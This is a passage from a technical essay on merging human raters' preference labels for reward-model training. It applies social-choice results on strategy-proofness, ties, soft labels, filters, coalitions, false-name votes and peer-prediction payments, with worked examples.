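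Lahiri and Pramanik's theorem shows that, in a strategy-proof version, when just enough raters take a side to escape the default, the other response must have the support of all of them. The developer can meet this condition by requiring three raters to support response a, instead of three to take a side. Ines then can't help b by reporting a tie, because her report for b never counted towards the three that a needs.

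This description is unique, although Basile and colleagues remark that it is not, unlike their own. For $n$ raters there are $2^n-1$ possible sets of quotas with default a and as many with default b. Together with the two constant rules, that makes $2^{n+1}$ descriptions for $2^{n+1}$ rules. Every rule has a description, so each has exactly one. The advantage of the list of quotas is that it is often shorter. Two quotas and a default describe the eleven-voter rule, while the shifting version needs a quota for every number from 2 to 11.

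### Rules that are onto but not unanimous

Any strategy-proof rule that is onto must choose a when every rater prefers a, whether or not raters may report ties. Because the rule is onto, a wins for some set of reports. Raters can then switch one at a time to reporting a preference for a, and strategy-proofness ensures that a still wins after each switch.

Unanimity requires more because it also covers cases in which some raters prefer one response and the rest are indifferent. Lahiri and Pramanik show that an onto, anonymous and strategy-proof rule can fail in these cases. Their example is the status-quo rule, which replaces a with b only if every rater prefers b. Suppose Ines and Jonas prefer b and Kofi reports a tie. Response a wins, although nobody prefers it. The rule is onto because b wins if all three prefer it, and it is strategy-proof because a rater who prefers b can only hurt b's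 chances by reporting anything else. For any number of raters, the rule's list is (1, 0).

Under another family of rules in the same paper, a wins if its lead, $p-q$, is at least some number $h$. All these rules are strategy-proof, since a change in a's favour can only increase its lead. With $h=1$ the rule is simple majority with ties going to b, and with $h=0$ ties go to a. Only these two values make the rule unanimous. If a must lead by two, for instance, it loses when one rater supports it and everyone else reports a tie.

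The failure can also occur without anonymity. Lahiri and Pramanik also consider a rule under which one voter decides alone, and option a wins if she is indifferent. If that voter is Ines and she reports a tie, option a wins even if every other rater prefers option b.

Lahiri and Pramanik argue that unanimity is not always desirable. In many elections a large share of voters abstain, and voters in India can choose "none of the above". They interpret both as possible expressions of indifference. When nearly everyone is indifferent, a unanimous rule leaves the decision to the few who are not, so with eleven raters, a single report for a decides the outcome even if the other ten report ties.

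But choosing a in that case pleases one rater and leaves the others no worse off. If a tie really means indifference and only the raters' preferences matter, it is hard to see why b should win. The case for b must rest on something else, such as the cost of replacing the current model or doubts about the lone label. If raters are there to provide evidence, ten ties suggest that the responses barely differ and the eleventh label may be a mistake. But the argument for overruling the only rater with a preference is much weaker if the raters are there as a representative public with authority to decide.

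Lahiri and Pramanik also say that under a unanimous and strategy-proof rule the outcome depends only on the voters who take a side. This overstates the contrast. On a panel of fixed size, the number of ties follows from the number of votes for each option, and a unanimous rule can still set a different quota for each number of ties. But it can't let the number of ties alone decide the result while some rater has a preference.

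The theory of the unanimous rules came first. In *Strategy-proof voting on the full preference domain*, Larsson and Svensson (2006) extended two classic theorems, including the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, to voters who may be indifferent. Their result combines sequential dictatorship, in which an indifferent dictator leaves the choice to the next voter, with a procedure called voting by extended committees. Lahiri and Pramanik explain that, for two options, voting by extended committees covers every rule that is unanimous and strategy-proof.

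Such a rule specifies, for every possible group of raters who take a side, which subgroups can make the option they favor win. If no rater takes a side, a tie-breaker decides the outcome. The specifications for different groups must be consistent. If some raters can win when Ines opposes them, they must also be able to win when she reports a tie. If they can't win even with her support, they can't win when she reports a tie either.

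Under anonymity, only the sizes of the subgroups matter, so the committees become Lahiri and Pramanik's shifting quotas, with a default that applies only when every rater is indifferent. There are $2^n$ of these rules, half of all the anonymous and strategy-proof rules. In the table for two raters, they are the four that choose a for "a, tie" and b for "tie, b".

### What is left of the case for majority

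Suppose a developer has five raters and uses majority rule whenever all of them take a side. There are 20 anonymous and strategy-proof rules that extend this to cases where some raters are indifferent. With a quota of three, the open points are those where neither response has three supporters. They form a three-by-three square, which has 20 permitted colourings. Of the 243 possible combinations of reports from five raters, 141 fall inside this square.

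Adding unanimity reduces the 20 rules to 12. Eight of these always follow the majority of the raters who take a side and differ only in which response wins when support is equal. The other four sometimes let the smaller side win. Two of them choose a whenever each response has at least one supporter but neither has three, so a wins with one supporter, two opponents and two indifferent raters. Both rules still satisfy the axioms, because no rater can gain by lying and a response with supporters and no opponents always wins.

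Lahiri and Pramanik examine a further axiom, solidarity, which requires that when one rater's preference changes, the others are either all at least as well off as before or all no better off. For five raters, 12 of the 62 onto rules satisfy it, and majority is not one of them. Each of the 12 has a fixed response that it picks whenever the raters disagree, however many are on each side, since otherwise a change of result would please some of the others and disappoint the rest.

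When every rater must prefer one response, majority is the only neutral quota rule on an odd panel. When all raters may report a tie, neutrality can't single out majority, because no rule that always picks one winner is neutral. If every rater reports a tie, swapping the two responses leaves the reports unchanged, but neutrality would require the winner to change.

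## What tie labels cost: tie-breaking, filters and soft labels

A single-valued, anonymous rule can't be neutral whenever as many raters prefer a as prefer b, because swapping a and b in every report leaves both counts unchanged. A panel on which every rater reports a tie is the extreme case.

Once raters may report ties, odd panels can also split evenly, because a single tie report leaves an even number of raters who take a side. Of the 243 possible combinations of reports from five raters, 51 give the two responses equal support.

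### How often the tie-break decides

Suppose each of three raters independently reports a 40% of the time, b 40% of the time and a tie 20% of the time. All three report ties on 0.8% of pairs, and they give one report of each kind on 19.2%, so the tie-break decides 20% of pairs. More generally, if each rater reports a tie with probability $\tau$ and otherwise favours either response equally often, the tie-break decides a share of

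$$\tau^3 + \tfrac{3}{2}\,\tau(1-\tau)^2.$$

That comes to about 7% of pairs when 5% of reports are ties, and 23% at MultiPref's tie rate of 26%. Adding raters reduces the share slowly. With 20% ties, five raters still leave 18% of pairs to the tie-break and seven leave 16%. The share is smaller when raters lean the same way. If 60% of reports favor a, 20% favor b and 20% are ties, three raters leave 15% of pairs to the tie-break.

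Allowing ties also weakens the case for using an odd number of raters. If raters must pick a side and are equally likely to pick either, four raters split evenly on 37.5% of pairs and three never do. If 20% of reports are ties, both sides get equal votes on 23% of pairs with four raters and 20% with three.

### A default, a coin or no label

Bubboloni and Gori (2017), in *Breaking ties in collective decision making*, note that many classical voting rules guarantee a single winner only when there are two alternatives and an odd number of voters. They treat each way of choosing one winner when such a rule leaves a tie as a tie-breaking rule, and look for those that keep weaker forms of anonymity and neutrality. When two responses have equal support, a deterministic rule that must pick one cannot fully satisfy both anonymity and neutrality.

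The simplest completion is a fixed default. If b wins every even split, the three raters above produce the label b on 60% of pairs and a on 40%, although they favour neither. When b always comes from the same model, a reward model trained on these labels will learn to score that model's responses higher, although the raters gave no reason to. A developer can avoid this by deciding at random, for each pair, which response counts as b. The default then favours each response half the time, so it is equivalent to breaking ties with a coin flip.

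Breaking ties with a coin flip keeps majority rule strategy-proof. The developer can flip the coin before reading any reports, then apply majority rule with ties going to a on heads and to b on tails. Each of these two tie-breaking rules is strategy-proof, so no rater gains by lying, even after seeing the coin. The procedure is also anonymous, and it is neutral in its probabilities because swapping every report swaps the two responses' chances of winning. The impossibility result doesn't apply because the reports alone no longer determine the winner.

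Allowing chance adds only lotteries over fixed strategy-proof rules, and the triangular grid gives a short proof for anonymous rules. A random rule assigns each point a probability $f(p,q)$ that a wins. For the same reason as before, it is strategy-proof if and only if $f$ never falls when a report changes in a's favour. Suppose we draw a number $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and let a win wherever $f(p,q)>u$. Each $u$ gives an ordinary colouring that satisfies the grid condition, and over the random draw of $u$, a wins with probability $f(p,q)$. Every anonymous, strategy-proof random rule is therefore a lottery over the fixed rules already described.

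Picot and Sen (2012), in *An extreme point characterization of random strategy-proof social choice functions*, prove the result for two alternatives without requiring anonymity. *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains* (2023) describes the general idea as chance deciding which deterministic rule to run. The result also holds in some settings with more options. Peters, Roy and colleagues (2017), in *An extreme point characterization of strategy-proof and unanimous probabilistic rules*, prove it for unanimous rules when people rank possible sites for something nobody wants nearby and each person has one worst site. But Gaurav, Picot and Sen (2017), in *The decomposition of strategy-proof random social choice functions on dichotomous domains*, show that it can fail when voters only sort the options into good and bad.

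Developers commonly use another such lottery, random dictatorship, when they keep one report per pair at random, as *ResponseRank* does. If a coin flip decides when that report is a tie, $a$ wins with probability $(p+t/2)/n$, where $p$ of the $n$ raters prefer $a$ and $t$ report ties. No rater can gain by lying. But if two raters prefer $a$, one prefers $b$ and two report ties, $b$ gets the label 40% of the time, whereas under majority voting $a$ always gets it.

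The third option is to return no label and leave the pair out of training. Strategy-proofness then depends on how raters rank that result. The same issue arises in referendums that can turn out invalid. In *Characterizing referenda with quorums via strategy-proofness*, Pauly (2013) assumes that a voter who wants "yes" ranks an invalid result between "yes" and "no", and that an indifferent voter does not care which of the three occurs. If the same holds for raters, majority voting that returns no label on even splits is strategy-proof.

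Without it, the guarantee can fail. Suppose Ines prefers a, Jonas prefers b, Kofi is indifferent, and the developer pays only for pairs that enter the training data. Honest reports split evenly, so the pair gets no label and no one is paid. If Ines would rather see b win than lose her fee, she reports a tie and b wins. Kofi can also get everyone paid by reporting a preference he doesn't have. A rater who wants to keep a topic out of training has the opposite motive and hides a preference to create an even split. Pauly mentions a voter similar to Ines, one who values participation so highly that any valid referendum is better than an invalid one.

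Whether the middle ranking is plausible depends on what happens to the pair afterwards. Pauly explains that when too few people take part in a Dutch city referendum, the city council votes on the issue and may or may not follow the majority of those who took part. A dropped pair is in a similar position, because the reward model still scores both responses, and the gap between their scores is estimated from other pairs. If a label for a raises a's score relative to b's and a label for b lowers it, dropping the pair ranks between the two labels for a rater who cares only about these two responses.

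### The same majority, different soft labels

A developer can also avoid naming a winner by training on a soft label, which records how divided the raters were. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, define it as the fraction of raters who prefer the first response, and put that fraction in the training loss where a 0 or 1 would otherwise go. Their definition assumes that every rater takes a side. With ties, there are two obvious ways to extend it:

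$$s_{\text{drop}} = \frac{p}{p+q}, \qquad s_{\text{half}} = \frac{p+t/2}{n} = \frac12 + \frac{p-q}{2n}.$$

The first ignores ties. The second counts each tie as half a vote for either side, as Christiano and colleagues did with their video clips. Both exceed one half exactly when $p>q$, so they always agree on the majority label. They can disagree considerably about its strength, as four panels of five raters show:

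| Prefer a | Prefer b | Ties | Majority label | Soft label, ties dropped | Soft label, half-votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | a | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | a | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | a | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | none | none | 0.50 |

For the first panel, dropping ties gives a score gap of 0.69, the same as a two-to-one vote, while half-votes give 0.41. With a penalty strength $\beta$ of 0.1, dropping ties multiplies the policy's odds of choosing a by about 1,000, while half-votes multiply them by about 58.

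Each method loses information. Dropping ties gives a panel with one report for a and four ties a soft label of 1, the same as a panel with five reports for a. No finite score gap fits that label exactly. Half-votes give the first three panels the same label, although one is divided, one is nearly indifferent and one is a mixture. Fang and colleagues observe that a Bradley–Terry model can represent disagreement only by shrinking the gap between scores. With half-votes, indifference also shrinks that gap.

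Fang and colleagues' remedy is a reward model that predicts both an average score and a variance for each response. Pairwise labels can't determine both, because multiplying every average and every standard deviation by the same positive number leaves all preference probabilities unchanged. They therefore add two coarse labels per response, one for whether it meets a low standard of quality and one for whether it meets a high standard. They prove that two such thresholds are enough to determine both quantities, up to estimation error. In their experiments, other AI models supplied these labels. A developer who wants them from people must ask raters an additional question.

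The better soft label again depends on the raters' role. Dropping ties is better when the raters represent the public. If they instead provide evidence about quality, half-votes are better because they preserve the information that most raters saw little difference.

*EditReward* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a reward model for image editing, uses a variant of the half-vote. Wu and colleagues collected scores for how well each edited image followed its instruction and how good it looked. When two images tied overall but each was better on one of these dimensions, they entered the pair twice, once with each image as the winner. The two entries pull the model's scores for the images together as a half-vote does, but with double weight, since a decided pair enters only once. They report smoother training and more consistent gains on held-out data. Their method also separates ties that involve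 a trade-off between the two dimensions from ties that don't, which a single tie button can't do.

Both soft labels satisfy the grid condition in the sense that a change in a's favour never lowers them. A rater who wants a's soft label as high as possible therefore gains nothing by lying. But a rater may want a lower label than her honest report would produce. Suppose Ines slightly prefers a and thinks 0.6 would be about right, while three of the other four raters report a and one reports b. Her honest report makes the label 0.8, but reporting b makes it 0.6. Majority labels don't give her this incentive, because they have no middle values.

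### Which filters reward a false tie

Developers often discard pairs on which raters seem too divided or too unsure. If "no label" is ranked between a and b, such a filter must pass the same test as any other rule, which is that a change in a's favour never moves the result away from a.

Several common practices pass. Taking the majority after dropping ties or counting them as half-votes passes, since both methods depend only on which side has more supporters. Counting every tie against a also passes. With five raters, a then needs three supporters whatever the others report, so the list of quotas is (3, 6). But this rule is heavily biased toward b, which wins 65% of the time in the earlier example with three evenly divided raters. The rule also fails unanimity, because a loses when one rater prefers it and four report ties.

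An agreement filter gives raters no reason to lie if it measures agreement only among those who take a side. For example, a developer can require a two-thirds majority of those raters, or a lead of two votes. The strictest version drops every pair with opposing reports. This lets one dissenter veto a label, but she does so by reporting honestly. However, it discards 58% of pairs in the three-rater example.

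Treating "tie" as a third candidate and keeping the most common report is less safe. Suppose two of four raters prefer a, Ines prefers b and Kofi reports a tie. If Ines reports b, the most common report is a. But she can block a by hiding her preference and reporting a tie, because a and "tie" then have two reports each and the developer drops the pair.

Minimum-turnout filters have the same fault. In the earlier example, where b stays unless three of five raters take a side, Ines saved b from a two-to-one defeat by reporting a tie. On the grid, a wins at $(2,1)$ but loses at $(2,0)$, where it has the same number of supporters and one fewer opponent. Returning "no label" instead of defaulting to b doesn't fix the filter. Ines can still prevent a label she dislikes, and a lone supporter of a can now do the same when b leads two to one. If each rater reports a tie 20% of the time and is otherwise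 equally likely to favour either response, 15% of pairs are open to this manipulation. At a tie rate of 40%, 26% are.

Here is how the main practices treat two panels of five raters:

| Practice | 2 for a, 1 for b, 2 ties | 1 for a, 4 ties | Can a false tie help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop ties, then take the majority | a | a | no |
| Count half-votes, then take the majority | a | a | no |
| Count ties against a | b | b | no |
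| Label if two-thirds of those taking a side agree | a | a | no |
| Label the majority's choice if three raters take a side | a | no label | yes |
| Label if three raters prefer the same response | no label | no label | no |

Referendums provide some evidence on the last two rows. Italy requires half of eligible voters to take part, and Rotterdam requires 30%, so opponents of a change can defeat it by staying at home. This is the no-show paradox. Denmark and some German states instead require a minimum number of votes for the change, so a "no" vote can't help the change pass. Pauly cites a statistical comparison of European referendums in which only participation quorums reduced turnout, which suggests that voters respond to the incentive to stay at home.

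Pauly also proves that, under the assumed ranking of results, the repaired filter is close to the only rule that meets a set of conditions. The rule must be anonymous and neutral, choose an option if every voter supports it, and meet a minimal strategy-proofness condition. It must also satisfy a quorum condition, under which a result that was invalid despite a majority stays invalid if more voters abstain. The only rules that qualify choose the majority's option if it reaches a fixed number of supporters. A filter that requires a minimum lead is strategy-proof but violates the quorum condition, because it can reject a three-to-two result and then accept it as three to nothing if the two minority voters abstain.

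The repair leaves fewer pairs labeled. With five evenly divided raters and 20% ties, the turnout filter labels 79% of pairs and the requirement of three supporters labels 63%. The difference consists entirely of two-to-one results with two ties, which are exactly the ones a dissenter could have blocked. A developer who uses the majority of those who take a side, and drops only even splits, can label 82% of pairs and is also safe. A minimum is therefore hard to justify unless low turnout is itself a sign of bad data.

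Maniquet and Morelli (2015), in *Approval quorums dominate participation quorums*, reach a similar conclusion when the organiser doesn't know how many voters there are. They show that a participation quorum can preserve the status quo when a well-informed planner would prefer reform, and can let reform pass when the planner would prefer the status quo. Vorobyev, Valei and Matveenko (2023), in *Approval vs. Participation Quorums*, show that when voting takes effort, both kinds of quorum can produce equilibria in which supporters of the status quo abstain strategically. Strategy-proofness assumes that an honest report takes no more effort than a false one. For a rater with two long answers to read, a tie may be the easiest report, even if the filter is strategy-proof in theory.

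### How often raters report ties

The largest body of evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed nearly 1.8 million votes cast there between May 2023 and August 2024. Raters could pick either answer, report a tie or say that both were bad. They reported ties in 18.7% of votes and called both answers bad in 17.0%. Each rater judged their own conversation, so there were no panels of votes to merge, but the figures show how often people decline to name a winner when they have that option.

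Other tie rates vary with the sample and with what counts as a tie. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) found a median tie rate of 11.4% among pairs of Chatbot Arena models with at least 200 non-tie votes, and a rate of 22.9% or higher in the tenth of these pairs with the most ties. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) put draws at roughly 30–40% of votes in three datasets from the same platform, covering text, web search and images. That range probably includes votes that both answers were bad, since ties and "both bad" votes together make up 35.7% of Chen and colleagues' data. With three raters who are each equally likely to prefer either answer, the tie-break would decide 19% of pairs if only ties count, and 27% if "both bad" votes count too.

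Merging the button for ties with the one for rejecting both answers is risky for another reason. Chen and colleagues followed pairs of models whose versions never changed. Within the same pair, the share of votes rejecting both answers rose by 1.7 percentage points a month, while the share of ties stayed flat. Raters became harder to satisfy, and the additional rejections replaced votes for either answer. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the remaining decisive votes showed no trend.

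If a developer records rejections as half-votes, this change in raters' standards would change the soft label. Suppose the stronger model wins two-thirds of decisive votes, and decisive votes fall from 70% to 56% of all votes, a decline about as large as the one in 2024. The soft label falls from 0.62 to 0.59, although neither model has changed and raters who choose a winner still favor the stronger model in the same proportion. If the developer drops rejections instead, the label stays at 0.67.

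A rater who rejects both answers may still clearly prefer one of them. In Chen and colleagues' model of a vote, she rejects both when even the better one falls short of her standard. Treating her vote as a tie hides any preference she has, even though she has no strategic motive.

### Whether a tie means indifference

Lee's data are consistent with raters reporting ties when they see little difference. Among pairs of models whose win rates were within ten points of 50%, the median tie rate was 21.1%, nearly twice the overall figure. The way ties are encoded therefore matters most for the pairs that are hardest to compare. If a tie counts as half a vote for each model, the margin equals the margin with ties dropped multiplied by the share of raters who take a side. At the 10th percentile of Lee's pairs, the distance from an even split fell from 13.3 points with ties dropped to 10.5 with half-votes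 and 9.3 with ties counted against one model. The drop to 9.3 points roughly doubles the number of votes needed to detect which model is better.

Tang and colleagues argue instead that draws reflect the question more than the models. They tested four systems that update models' ratings after each vote. Ignoring all updates from draws made the systems' predictions of later votes, including draws, 0.5–3.0% better on average, in relative terms. Omitting the same number of votes at random made almost no difference. Draws were about 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, as graded by an AI model. The chance of a draw had little connection with how close the two models' ratings were.

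The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Lee compared average tie rates across 34 heavily sampled pairs of models, whereas Tang and colleagues asked how well a rating gap predicts a draw in a single vote, which depends heavily on the question the models were asked. Both findings are consistent with reading a tie as indifference between two responses. If both models correctly name the capital of France, a rater can be indifferent between the answers even though one model is far better. That tie is informative for a reward model, which scores responses, and misleads only when someone uses it to rank the models.

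A more serious doubt is whether raters have any preference to report. Survey researchers call an answer a non-attitude when the person has no opinion but responds anyway, perhaps to cooperate or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that training data for reward models contain many such answers. They examined two datasets in which people gave scores up to 100. In one, PRISM, they found 44 cases where the same rater had scored an identical exchange more than once and the scores differed by at least 15 points. They classed 25 of these as non-attitudes. One rater gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

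In the other dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful requests were. When the same person rated two requests that meant the same thing, the scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One rater scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and a reworded version at 0. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6% of requests.

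That figure doesn't measure how many verdicts rest on non-attitudes, because removing raters at random would also flip some close majorities. The direction of the change is more informative. Raters with below-median inconsistency gave harm scores 13 points higher on average, so the errors don't simply cancel out in a larger panel. This doesn't prove that the consistent raters are right, since someone who gives every request 100 is perfectly consistent. The scale's upper limit may also account for part of the link between consistency and high scores. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves the resulting reward model.

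They also accept that many direct comparisons, especially between a clearly better and a clearly worse response, rest on stable preferences. The evidence comes from scores rather than pairwise labels, and it bears most on judgments about harm, politics or tone, which the interface strongly influences. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding an "I don't know" option greatly changed the distribution of answers.

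Ties can leave a vote evenly split, so that the developer has to flip a coin. A forced choice, such as the one Wang and colleagues gave their raters, makes the indifferent raters flip coins instead. Suppose three of five raters have a view and favour a by two to one, while the other two have none. If raters may report ties, a wins. If the two indifferent raters have to choose and each tosses a fair coin, b wins a quarter of the time. Their choices may also be biased. If each picks b 70% of the time because they tend to choose the response they see first, b wins 49% of the time. A developer's coin flip affects the result only when support is equal, and it isn't biased towards longer answers, as a rater's choice may be.

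A tie button helps, but it combines raters who judged two responses equal with raters who had no basis for comparing them. Separate buttons, as in Christiano and colleagues' study, keep the second group out of the soft label without discarding evidence that two responses are close. Neither button protects against a rater who has a firm view and misreports it. Consistency tests don't catch this either, since a rater who favours the same company's model on every pair will pass them all.

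## Coalitions, duplicate accounts and paid raters

Under majority rule, a rater with a firm view has no reason to misreport it if she acts alone, has one vote and cares only about which response gets the label. But raters may know each other, one person may hold several accounts, and many raters work for money.

### What a group can achieve

*Group strategy-proof social choice functions with binary ranges and arbitrary domains* (Barberà, Berga and Moreno, 2010) defines several degrees of protection against groups that misreport. A rule is weakly group strategy-proof if no group of raters can misreport and get a result that every member likes better. It is strongly group strategy-proof if no group can misreport so that at least one member gains and none loses. The strong version is harder to satisfy because it also covers groups that include indifferent raters.

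With two responses, every strategy-proof rule is also weakly group strategy-proof, meaning that no group can misreport in a way that benefits every member. Suppose b wins under honest reports, and every member of a group prefers a and has reported a. If they switch to false reports one at a time, each switch takes support away from a, which can't turn a win for b into a win for a under a strategy-proof rule. So the supporters of a can't gain by conspiring, however many they are. Basile, Rao and Rao (2020), in *The structure of two-valued strategy-proof social choice functions with indifference*, note that a rule can be individually strategy-proof without being group strategy-proof when there are infinitely many voters, but a panel of raters is finite.

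The argument fails once an indifferent rater joins the group. Suppose two of seven raters prefer a, three prefer b and two are indifferent. If everyone is honest, b wins three to two. If the indifferent pair report preferring a instead, a wins four to three. The two supporters of a are better off and the indifferent pair are no worse off, so majority rule fails the strong test.

This situation is common. With five raters, a 20% tie rate and raters otherwise equally likely to prefer either response, on 33% of pairs both responses have supporters and the raters who reported ties could together decide the winner. At MultiPref's tie rate of 26%, the figure is 40%.

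An indifferent rater may do a colleague this favour for nothing, and a small payment gives her a reason to do it. Every member of the group then gains, but the weak guarantee doesn't apply because it assumes that raters care only about the label. The buyer can even make the deal self-enforcing by promising to pay only if a wins. In the seven-rater example, if even splits go to b, a wins only if both indifferent raters keep their side of the bargain. But the buyer must be able to learn the merged label, which a developer has little reason to publish.

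### Rules that pass the strong test

The triangular grid shows how few anonymous rules pass the strong test. Suppose each response has at least one supporter and Kofi is indifferent. If Kofi's report could change the winner, he could help the losing side without making himself worse off, so the rule would fail. Changing his report from a tie to a or b must therefore not change the winner. On the grid, each point where both responses have supporters must have the same colour as the point to its right and the point above it. With three or more raters, these steps connect all such points, so the same response wins on every divided panel.

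Unless the rule always picks the same response, a response must win when it is the only one with supporters. If it lost, the whole panel could agree on reports that make it win, which would please its supporters and leave the other raters no worse off. This leaves open only which response wins when every rater reports a tie.

That leaves four rules plus the two constant ones. With five raters, these six are among 64 rules that are anonymous and strategy-proof. Manjunath (2012), in *Group strategy-proofness and voting between two alternatives*, calls the four "consensus" rules. He proves that, with more than two people, only consensus and constant rules pass the strong test, even without assuming anonymity. Barberà and colleagues call the same four veto rules, because a single report for the favoured response blocks the other.

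The status-quo rule, which replaces a with b only if every rater supports b, looks similar but fails because a lone indifferent rater can please all the others by reporting b.

Consensus rules are a poor substitute for majority voting. The favoured response, a, wins even with one supporter against four opponents. If five raters each call 20% of pairs ties and otherwise prefer either response equally often, both responses have supporters on 84% of pairs, and the rule gives all of these pairs to a.

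A developer willing to discard data can do better with the strictest agreement filter, which drops every pair with opposing reports. This filter is neutral, and it passes the strong test if raters rank "no label" between the two labels. Indifferent raters can't help the losing side win, because a single opposing report still blocks the label. But the filter discards the same 84% of pairs, which is a lot of data to lose for protection against favours between raters. It also leaves one kind of vote-buying possible, since a supporter of b can pay the only supporter of a to report a tie.

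### One person with several accounts

Under an anonymous rule, three reports for option *a* from one person have the same effect as reports from three people. If *a* is losing by three to two, one of its supporters can open a second account to force a tie and a third to give it a majority.

A rule is false-name-proof if nobody ever gains by using extra accounts to cast more votes. Majority rule does not meet this condition. Because extra accounts change the number of votes, the condition applies to a family of rules, one for each panel size.

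Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, consider only exact copies of a voter's own vote. They combine this weak form of false-name-proofness with participation, the property that nobody gains by abstaining, and assume that all preferences are strict. Under these conditions, a copy never changes the result. Suppose someone adds a copy of Ines's vote. The new result is no better for Ines, by false-name-proofness, and no worse, because by participation a real rater with her preference would not lose by casting that vote. Since her preference is strict, the result must be the same.

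Removing copies one at a time leaves at most one vote for each response, so a hundred votes against one must give the same result as one against one. A rule that always picks a winner must favour a fixed response when the vote is one against one, so it can't be neutral. With strict reports, the only remaining rules are the constant rules and the consensus rules, under which a fixed response wins if it has any support.

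Requiring strategy-proofness instead of participation gives the same result. Fioravanti and Massó (2024), in *False-name-proof and strategy-proof voting rules under separable preferences*, show that if a rule must also be onto, the quota for a must be either always one vote or always unanimity, whatever the panel size. Even a small relaxation of unanimity fails. Suppose a needs every vote on panels of up to three, but may have one opponent on larger panels. With two votes for a and one for b, a loses, but if a supporter of a votes twice, a has three votes out of four and wins. Fioravanti and Massó call the surviving rules unappealing when there are many voters.

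Randomization restores neutrality, but the resulting rules make little use of vote counts. *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Conitzer, 2007) describes all the neutral random rules under which nobody gains by casting extra votes or by abstaining. With two responses, the best of these rules picks the unanimous choice if there is one and otherwise flips a coin. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, point out that this rule flips a coin even when one side has 100 votes and the other has one.

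They get closer to majority rule by assuming that each extra vote costs something, such as the effort of opening another account. Let $c$ be that cost as a fraction of what the voter would gain if her favourite won instead of losing. An extra vote is then worthless to her if it raises her favourite's chance of winning by at most $c$. The best neutral rule lets a unanimous choice win outright. When both responses have votes, the leader wins with probability

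$$\min\left\{1,\ \tfrac12 + c \cdot \text{lead}\right\}.$$

If $c$ is at least one half, this is majority rule. If $c$ is smaller, chance partly decides a close vote. Voters can also share the cost of extra votes. With $c = 0.15$ and two votes on each side, the two supporters of $a$ can each add a vote, which raises $a$'s chance of winning from 50% to 80%. Each supporter then gains 30 percentage points at a cost equivalent to 15. Wagman and Conitzer derive a second rule that removes this incentive by responding even less to a lead.

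The table gives the majority's chance of winning on panels of five raters with strict preferences. The last column averages over all possible panels, assuming each rater is equally likely to prefer either response.

| Rule | 3 to 2 | 4 to 1 | 5 to 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Best rule if an extra vote costs 0.15 | 65% | 95% | 100% | 77% |
| Best rule if groups can share that cost | 57.5% | 77.5% | 100% | 66% |
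| Best rule if extra votes are free | 50% | 50% | 100% | 53% |

Wagman and Conitzer prove that the first cost-based rule's chance of choosing the majority's favourite approaches 100% as the electorate grows, because the lead is then rarely small enough to require a lottery. But with $c = 0.1$ and between one third and two thirds of voters preferring a, the version for groups picks the minority's favourite at least 40% of the time in the limit.

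Neither result is very reassuring for a developer who merges labels. Panels of three or five raters are far from the limit, and a second account can vote on thousands of pairs, so the cost per extra vote may be close to zero. It makes more sense to keep majority rule and try to hold each person to one vote. *Evaluating Resistance to False-Name Manipulations in Elections* makes the realistic assumption that an organiser can limit duplicate identities, for instance with CAPTCHAs, but can't eliminate them. It treats the number of identities per voter as random and looks for a statistical way to judge whether the winner is the right one.

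Unlike the organizers of most elections, developers can also decide who judges which pair, and assigning accounts at random mostly prevents duplicates from swinging individual merged labels. Suppose one person controls five of 500 accounts, and the developer draws five accounts at random for each pair. Two or more of her accounts land on the same panel for fewer than one pair in a thousand, so she almost never gets extra votes on a pair. However, she votes on about 5% of pairs instead of the 1% she would judge with one account, so her opinions still count five times in the dataset as a whole.

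### Paying for judgments

Strategy-proofness does not give a rater who earns a flat fee per label any reason to read the responses. The usual remedy is to make her pay depend on her reports. Since nobody knows the correct answer to most comparisons, the developer has to judge each report against other raters' reports, which is called peer prediction.

The simplest version pays two raters when they agree on the same pair, so raters who always choose the response shown first will always be paid. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) avoids this problem by comparing each report with two others, one that should tend to agree with it and one that should tend to disagree.

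Suppose Ines compares a with b, Jonas compares c with b, and Kofi compares c with a. Code each report as 1 if the rater prefers the first response named here and −1 otherwise. Ines receives

$$s_{\text{Ines}}\, s_{\text{Jonas}} - s_{\text{Ines}}\, s_{\text{Kofi}}.$$

She earns a bonus for agreeing with Jonas and pays a penalty for agreeing with Kofi. If Ines finds a better than b, then b is probably weak and a is probably strong. She should therefore expect c to do better against b than against a. The possible payments are:

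| Jonas prefers | Kofi prefers | Ines reports a | Ines reports b |
|---|---|---|---|
| c to b | a to c | +2 | −2 |
| c to b | c to a | 0 | 0 |
| b to c | a to c | 0 | 0 |
| b to c | c to a | −2 | +2 |

Ines gains when the other two reports together imply her own. In the first row, a beats c and c beats b, which supports her report that a beats b.

For example, suppose all six rankings of the three responses are equally likely and each rater judges a pair correctly 80% of the time. If Ines finds a better than b, there is a 56% chance that Jonas prefers c and a 44% chance that Kofi does. On average, Ines earns 0.24 units by reporting honestly, loses 0.24 by reporting falsely, and earns nothing by tossing a coin. If all three raters always choose the first response named, every payment is zero.

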